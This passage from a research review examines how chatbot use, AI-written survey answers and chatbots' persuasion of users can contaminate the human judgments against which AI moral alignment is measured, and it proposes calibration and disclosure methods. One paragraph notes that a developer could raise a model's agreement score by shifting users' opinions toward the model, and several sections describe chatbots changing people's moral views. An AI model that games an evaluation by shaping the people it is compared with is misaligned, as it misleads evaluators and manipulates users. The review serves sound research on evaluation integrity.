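| Teng and colleagues | Change in immorality ratings when the chatbot argued for leniency | −0.50 points | −0.67 points after two weeks |
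| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | Change in agreement with a policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | Change in agreement with a policy | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, although one difference between their groups shrank by about two-fifths and another by about a quarter in only two weeks. They take the remaining differences as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments. But the final test reused dilemmas that participants had already discussed, so some may have remembered their answers. New dilemmas based on the same principles would have been a better test.

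The Hong Kong result needs more caution. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more ordinary one next time, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. Average ratings in the comparison condition stayed level, but they were close to the midpoint, so high ratings falling and low ratings rising could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation. The finding that influence grows after the conversation ends still needs replication in a larger sample.

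The British study provides the best evidence on how long the effect lasts, and it partly supports both sides. Months later, about six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared, but the effect of a single conversation was still detectable. If a tenth of a survey's respondents had each had such a conversation, the average would be off by about 0.19 points out of 100, somewhat more than 1% contamination would cause with the average gap that Pew found. The conversations were about policies, though, and people may hold moral convictions more firmly.

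### From one conversation to a population

In all three of these studies, researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a position, unlike in most everyday use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3.2% of regular ChatGPT users' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. But regular users have many conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

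A human reference moves only if the influence also pushes most users in the same direction. If a chatbot advises half its users to push the stranger and the other half not to, as ChatGPT might have done in 2022, many individuals may change their minds while the average hardly moves. Newer models may be more consistent. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It also raises the possibility that the model learns a moral leaning from its users and then reinforces it in them. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys and found that the models rated most topics as more acceptable than people did and understated the differences between cultures. If users moved towards such models, their moral views would become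 more permissive and more alike.

That language models narrow people's opinions is so far a prediction. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models trained mostly on dominant languages and cultures will restrict the variety of their users' views, and *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) warns that models may amplify some values and suppress others. Neither measures a change in the spread of people's moral opinions. A small change would be hard to detect. If everyone moved 2% of the way towards the same answer, a standard deviation of 2.00 would fall to 1.96, but the difference between the standard deviations of two surveys of 1,000 people each has a standard error of about 0.06. If everyone moved 10% of the way, the standard deviation would fall to 1.80, which should be detectable.

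### Whether influenced judgments count as human values

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home against his wishes, and the chatbot argues that it would not. She thinks about it for a week and then, in a supervised survey, rates such a decision as more acceptable than she would have before the conversation.

One view is that the survey should record her answer like any other, because people have always formed their values under the influence of parents, clergy, friends and newspapers. Nobody would propose leaving her out if she had asked her sister instead. Without the chatbot, other people would still have influenced her. When Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI, some asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have asked a chatbot.

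The opposing view is that nobody should grade a model against opinions that it, or a similar model, helped to produce. If the gap between a model and people shrinks, either may have moved towards the other, and a comparison made today cannot show which. A company could therefore improve its model's score by changing users' opinions instead of the model. Her sister's advice does not create this problem, because nobody is testing the sister and she does not advise millions of other respondents. Lyu and colleagues warn that building moral principles into chatbots could amount to covert "moral engineering" of their users.

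A possible compromise is to ask how the chatbot changed her mind. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish between being convinced by a model's reasons, which can improve a person's moral understanding, and deferring to the model, which can hold it back. By this test, her answer counts if the argument persuaded her, and her week of reflection makes that more likely.

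But researchers would struggle to apply this criterion. When Landes and colleagues varied the reasons a model gave for its recommendation, good reasons persuaded people no more than giving none, although absurd ones may have made the recommendation less persuasive. The woman may have spent the week considering the argument or justifying a conclusion she had already accepted, and the trolley experiment suggests she could not reliably say which. Applying the test only to chatbots would also be odd, since people often defer to clergy and relatives too.

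The better answer depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A survey that left out her rating would misreport what people think now. But her rating is weak evidence that a model reached the same judgment as people independently, just as a witness's account is weak corroboration of a statement the witness has already read. Absorbed influence is therefore a reason to infer less from agreement between models and people, not a reason to discard the answers. An assisted response is different because the chatbot's answer may never have become the participant's opinion.

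### Designs that could measure the effect

The cheapest design is to record chatbot use in the survey and compare users with non-users. Hours of use are a crude measure, so the questions should also cover how long people have used chatbots and whether they ask for moral advice. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, how giving up AI affected participants' loneliness depended on how long they had had a ChatGPT account, but not on how much time they spent on it each day. Donated chat histories would be more accurate than memory. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, notes that such logs record natural behaviour but are not enough on their own to establish cause and effect.

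Users and non-users would probably have different values even if chatbots influenced nobody. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) predicts that religious people will be more open to AI advice. If that is right, a survey might find more disapproval of euthanasia among people who consult chatbots simply because more of them are religious.

Repeated surveys can reduce this problem. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three waves of an American survey to imitate a randomised trial. The researchers recorded how often people used AI at the start and then examined later depression. Moral judgments could be studied the same way, by comparing frequent AI users with less frequent users who had similar backgrounds and views at the start. The method cannot correct for differences that the survey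 did not measure.

Random assignment removes such differences, except those due to chance. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Of the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, and 81% of these complied fully. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. The study did not ask about moral views, but researchers could add a set of dilemmas to the same design.

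Such a trial would need more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations on a single rating, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. At Zhao and colleagues' rates, payments to participants would total about $208,000. On the invented moral item, 0.1 standard deviations is 0.2 points, or a fifth of the gap between people and the model. Averaging over many items and adjusting for earlier answers would make smaller shifts detectable. Larger trials are also feasible. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week chatbot experiment with more than 12,000 French adults.

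The harder problem is that two weeks without a chatbot may not undo years of influence. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, most of the effect remained after two weeks, so people who abstained would keep most of what they had absorbed. A trial that found no difference could mean that chatbots have no influence or that their influence lasts. Lasting influence also weakens studies that switch the same person between access and abstinence, such as the University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, because views formed in one phase would carry over into the next. The people who gave up AI also spent time with more people, which may itself change moral views.

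Re-interviewing people who answered the same questions before 2022 would capture influence that has built up over years. An invented example shows why the earlier answers matter:

| Average rating | 2019 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who became regular chatbot users | 4.5 | 4.8 | +0.3 |
| People who did not | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |

A survey in 2026 alone would find a difference of 0.6 points between the groups, but 0.5 points of it existed before any of them had used ChatGPT. Researchers could attribute the remaining 0.1 to chatbots only if the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the panel members also answered the question in, say, 2016, researchers can test that assumption by checking whether the groups were already moving apart. They can also compare questions, because chatbots should change users' answers most where models' answers differ widely from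 people's and hardly at all where the two agree. There is no reason to expect ordinary moral drift to follow that pattern.

The second round of interviews should use the same mode as the first, with enough supervision to stop participants from using a model to answer, since that would also move users' answers towards the model's. Even then, the comparison may understate the total effect. People who never use a chatbot still talk to those who do, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. If non-users have absorbed some influence this way, subtracting the change in their answers removes part of the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

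## How to choose and combine references

No source of human judgments is best on every count, as a comparison of the five main options shows:

| Option | Protection against agents | Protection against assisted responses | Protection against absorbed influence | Covers new questions | Representativeness | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted panel | Good so far | Partial | None | Yes | Fair: volunteers, many of whom take hundreds of studies | Low |
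| Keystroke monitoring, added to a panel | Partial | Good for text, weak for ratings | None | Yes | As the panel, minus people it wrongly flags | Low, plus time to review flags |
| Verified identity, added to a panel | Partial: limits accounts per person | None | None | Yes | Worse than the panel if many people refuse | Low to medium |
| Proctored or in-person collection | Strong | Strong | None | Yes | Poor for a campus laboratory, best for a random sample of addresses | High |
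| Archive from before 2022 | Almost complete | Almost complete | Almost complete | No | Poor for website visitors, best for national random samples | Lowest |

The main choice is between a vetted panel, supervised collection and an archive. Keystroke monitoring and identity checks protect a sample the researcher has already chosen.

### What the choice depends on

The choice depends on what share of answers to this kind of task come from language models, how much models and people differ on these questions, how quickly moral views change, and how much the way a survey is conducted, such as online or in person, affects the answers. The researcher must also decide whether judgments influenced by chatbots count as human values.

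An invented example shows how much each of these matters. A researcher wants to know how people rate an act when they answer in private. The first row of the table assumes that 6% of the panel's answers come from a model, the share of Prolific respondents who failed AI tests in the audit described earlier. It also assumes that the model's average rating is 1 point above people's, that the archive is five years old, that opinion moves by 0.02 points a year, and that an interviewer's presence shifts answers by 0.14 points. In the European Social Survey, answers moved by an extra 0.07 standard deviations in countries that stopped using interviewers, which equals 0.14 points on a rating with a standard deviation of 2. Each later row changes one assumption.

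| What changes | Error of the panel | Error of interviews | Error of the archive | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Panel |
| Contamination rises from 6% to 20% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Archive |
| The gap rises from 1 point to 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Archive |
| Drift falls from 0.02 to 0.01 points a year | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | Archive |
| The mode effect falls from 0.14 to 0.02 points | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | Interviews |
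| Influenced judgments no longer count | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Archive |

The last row assumes that 63% of people use chatbots and have moved a tenth of the way towards the model's answer, and that the errors point in the same direction. None of the figures includes sampling error. If the question is new and no archive exists, interviews become the most accurate choice in the second and third rows.

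The contamination rate matters most. At the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues observed, the panel's error in the first row would be 0.01 points, and none of the other four changes alone would make another source more accurate. A researcher should therefore find out how often people on the chosen platform seek help with this kind of task before paying for supervision.

Lin argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that each study has to specify whose thinking it is about to settle whether judgments influenced by a chatbot count. A study of what people conclude unaided should exclude a chatbot's help. Some of that help may belong in the data if the study is about how people decide in daily life, where many of them ask a chatbot first.

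### Calibrating a large online sample

A researcher can also combine two sources, using a small supervised sample to correct a large online one. The small one is called a calibration sample. The procedure for a set of vignettes, the short stories that participants judge, is:

1. Collect online ratings of every vignette.
2. Draw some of the vignettes at random. Choosing the ones on which models seem most likely to go wrong would exaggerate the correction.
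3. Have people rate those vignettes again under supervision, with the same wording and scale.
4. For each repeated vignette, subtract the supervised average from the online average. Then take the mean of these differences.
5. Subtract that mean from the online average for the whole set.

Suppose there are 500 vignettes and the researcher repeats 50 of them. The online ratings are 0.12 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error is 0.40/√50 = 0.057, so the 95% confidence interval for the correction is 0.12 plus or minus 0.11. If the online average for all 500 vignettes is 4.20, the corrected average is 4.08, with an interval from 3.97 to 4.19.

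The correction applies to the average, not to individual vignettes, because the gap between models and people varies too much between vignettes.

Getting the standard deviation down to 0.40 takes many ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and each vignette gets 50 ratings online and 50 under supervision, the differences between the online and supervised averages will have a standard deviation of √(4/50 + 4/50) = 0.40 from chance alone. With 20 ratings in each setting, that standard deviation would be 0.63, and the correction would be uncertain by about 0.18 points either way.

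The formula also assumes that errors on different vignettes are unrelated, which is false when the same people rate many of them. Suppose 100 supervised participants each rate 25 of the 50 vignettes, and their general leniency varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The group's average leniency then adds an error of about 0.7/√100 = 0.07 points, however many vignettes they rate. The standard error rises from 0.057 to about 0.09, and the interval for the correction now includes zero. Recruiting more people and giving each fewer vignettes is better.

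### Double sampling and prediction-powered inference

The idea goes back at least to 1938, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman described double sampling, in which a researcher measures something cheap in a large sample and something expensive in a smaller part of it. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general version for machine-learning predictions, which are plentiful but sometimes wrong. They take the average prediction over a large dataset and subtract the predictions' average error in a small dataset with trusted measurements. They note that for averages, this is the difference estimator from survey statistics. Their method makes no assumptions about how the predictions arise, so online ratings can serve as the predictions and supervised ratings as the trusted measurements.

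The cheap source can be biased and still be useful, as long as its ratings rise and fall with those of the trusted one. In the example, suppose the vignettes' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The 50 supervised vignettes alone would give the average for the whole set to within about 0.33 points. Adding the online ratings narrows this to 0.11, because the researcher has to estimate only the difference between the two settings, which varies much less from vignette to vignette than the ratings do.

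Replacing the online participants with a model would help far less. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, using census data to predict how people would answer. Conventional machine-learning predictions made the surveys' estimates of averages as precise as those from surveys with about 7% to 12% more respondents, and language model predictions helped less. They predicted individuals' answers, which are harder to predict than a vignette's average rating, but their result still suggests that even contaminated ratings from real people may be a better cheap source than simulated respondents.

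A more flexible version multiplies the online ratings by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the method above, and setting it to 0 ignores the online ratings. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as one from the trusted data alone. If an online source's ratings barely correlate with the supervised ones, the best weight will be close to zero.

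The guarantee is relative to using only the supervised ratings, so calibration can still give a less accurate result than using the online ratings uncorrected. Correcting the online ratings reduces the typical error only if their bias is larger than the correction's standard error. With a 1-point gap and a standard error of 0.057, this requires contamination above about 5.7%. At 1% contamination, the correction would remove an error of 0.01 points and add one of about 0.057. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 1,600 repeated vignettes, more than three times as many as the whole set contains. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides free software for planning sample sizes in such designs.

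AI use alone is therefore rarely a reason to calibrate a vetted panel. The supervised ratings are still a useful check on how wrong the online average could be. In the example, the interval shows that the two settings are unlikely to differ by more than about 0.23 points.

### What the difference contains

The 0.12-point difference may have little to do with AI. If laboratory volunteers rate vignettes that panel members rated at home, the difference includes contamination, the mode effect and any difference in views between the two groups. Subtracting all of it makes the online average resemble the laboratory average, which helps only if the laboratory average is closer to what the researcher wants to measure.

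The researcher recruits people who agree in advance to either arrangement, then randomly assigns half to answer alone online and half to answer under supervision. The two groups should have similar views, apart from chance differences, but the result applies only to people willing to be supervised.

Refusals after assignment can undo this. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which covers correcting a language model's predictions of consumers' answers, sets out what a valid correction needs when some people do not respond. The researcher must know who was invited, including those who never answered. People of every type must have had some chance of responding, and it must be reasonable to assume that those who refused would have answered like participants with the same recorded characteristics. Without such an assumption, the data give only a range. If 20% of those assigned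 to supervision drop out and the rest average 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, the average for the whole group could be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.6, which is far too wide to support a correction of 0.12.

Random assignment also leaves the mode effect in place, though having both halves answer privately on the same kind of screen should reduce it.

Comparing vignettes can help to separate the mode effect from contamination, which shifts each vignette by εδ. If supervision shifts every vignette by about the same amount, *m*, then

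online average − supervised average = *m* + εδ.

The researcher can plot this difference against the gap for each of the 50 vignettes and fit a straight line. The slope estimates the contamination rate, and the line's height where the gap is zero estimates the mode effect. The researcher should calculate the differences and the gaps from separate halves of the supervised ratings, because a chance error shared by both would bias the slope.

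If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this method would estimate ε from 50 vignettes to within about 7 percentage points at best. That is precise enough to confirm a rate like the 41% of suspect responses on Mechanical Turk, but not to distinguish 1% from zero. The estimate may also be too low if being watched pushes people towards the socially approved answers that models tend to give.

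### A population's average view

The right reference also depends on what the researcher wants to compare. For an average over many questions, a vetted panel weighted to match the population is usually enough at 1% contamination. Calibration becomes worthwhile when contamination is several times higher or the gaps are unusually large. If an archive covers the question, it is a cheap second check.

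The calibration sample has to come from the population the researcher wants to describe. Wei and Zhu stress that both samples must represent the same population and that the method cannot make an unrepresentative sample representative. Correcting a national panel with ratings from a campus laboratory would move its average towards the views of students. For a national average, a better calibration sample is a random sample of addresses, with respondents entering their answers privately on an interviewer's tablet.

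### The spread of disagreement

Subtracting 0.12 from every rating changes the average but not the spread, which contamination may have narrowed or widened. To correct the spread, the researcher has to calibrate the share of answers at or below each point on the scale. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this approach for medians and other quantiles. If 30% of the online ratings of the repeated vignettes are 2 or lower, compared with 34% of the supervised ratings, the researcher adds 4 percentage points to the online share for the whole set. Repeating this at each point gives a corrected distribution.

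Rare views need much larger samples. In the earlier example, 5% of people accept a cruel act that the model never accepts, so 10% contamination would reduce the measured share to 4.5%. With 2,500 ratings in each setting, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the calibration sample would probably miss the change. Detecting it reliably would take well over 15,000 ratings in each setting, and supervision might discourage people from admitting the view. A large vetted panel that lets people answer privately is usually the better choice for such views.

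Measuring how much people disagree about a vignette also takes more raters than measuring their average rating. With 50 ratings and a true standard deviation of 2, the measured standard deviation could easily be off by 0.4 points. A researcher with a fixed budget who wants to know how divided people are should use fewer vignettes and have more people rate each one.

### Reasons in free text

Written reasons can't be averaged like ratings, but a researcher can sort them into categories, such as appeals to fairness or duty, and calibrate the share in each. If participants pasted their reasons from a chatbot, however, no correction can recover what they would have written, so prevention matters more for written reasons than for ratings.

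Detection software is a poor substitute, because survey answers are short. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that existing detectors are meant for long texts, not for fragments spread over several answer boxes. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) compared researchers' judgments with an automated detector's on four datasets. The two agreed only partly, and neither was certain to be right. In one dataset, length limits kept the detector from scoring 47 of the responses that the researchers considered legitimate. In another, the detector rated as entirely AI-generated nine responses that the researchers had considered legitimate.

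Spoken answers avoid much of this difficulty. Rilla and colleagues suggest live sessions in which participants answer aloud, for example on Zoom, though they warn that recording raises privacy concerns. A small sample can often be enough for a study of reasons, because the study aims to find out which considerations people raise. Sixty interviews give about a 95% chance that at least one participant will mention a reason that 5% of people would give. The researcher can then ask a large panel to rate how important each reason is, which needs no writing.

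Some help with writing may be acceptable. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when they would accept language model use in crowdsourced text. Of the 120 who answered, 14 said never, while 22 would allow editing or grammar correction. Such editing is harmless in a study of which moral considerations people mention, but not in a study of how emotionally they express them. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend that researchers who allow such help tell participants what is permitted, with examples, and record which tool each person used, for what, and how much they relied on it.

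### What researchers should disclose

The most detailed recent guidance on human baselines comes from a different field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Under this standard, developers who compare a model with people should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. They should also report the uncertainty in the human results, any differences between the human test and the model's, how much time and what resources participants had, and whether there were signs that participants had not followed instructions.

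AI use falls under resources and instructions. The sample text in the standard describes experts who had unrestricted internet access "excluding AI assistance tools". But none of the three items on human baselines requires developers to explain how they enforced such a rule. The sample experts worked remotely for up to eight hours, with breaks, so a reader would have to trust that they complied.

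Developers' practice already varies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed how academic language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025 reported human evaluations of longer machine-written texts. Many papers omitted important details, even though the review counted any mention of a detail, however brief. It recommends 20 criteria as a minimum template.

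For research on values, Lin's proposals are closer to what is needed. They include a minimum reporting checklist for online studies in vulnerable settings and stricter collection for data that carry more of the argument. A quick online sample may be good enough for choosing the wording of a vignette, but the ratings behind a published claim that a model shares human values need better protection. Applied to a human reference, this guidance would lead a researcher to report:

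- when and where people answered, how the researcher recruited them, and whether anyone supervised them;
- what the instructions said about AI and how the researcher checked compliance;
- how many answers the researcher excluded and why, with the results before and after;
- the average answers of popular chatbots to the same questions, from which readers can calculate the shift at any contamination rate;
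- how often participants use chatbots in daily life.

Disclosure is especially important when researchers supply the AI help themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw a language model's suggestions and could accept or reject them. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but workers who saw them felt more confident and often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels. Language models scored significantly higher when graded against these assisted labels than against labels from people working alone. A paper that described both sets as human judgments would hide the reason for the higher score.

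Full disclosure can weaken tests for detecting AI agents, which work best when they stay secret. For details that could help someone make a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement. A journal or data archive could serve as the third party for AI tests, while the paper reports how many respondents failed.
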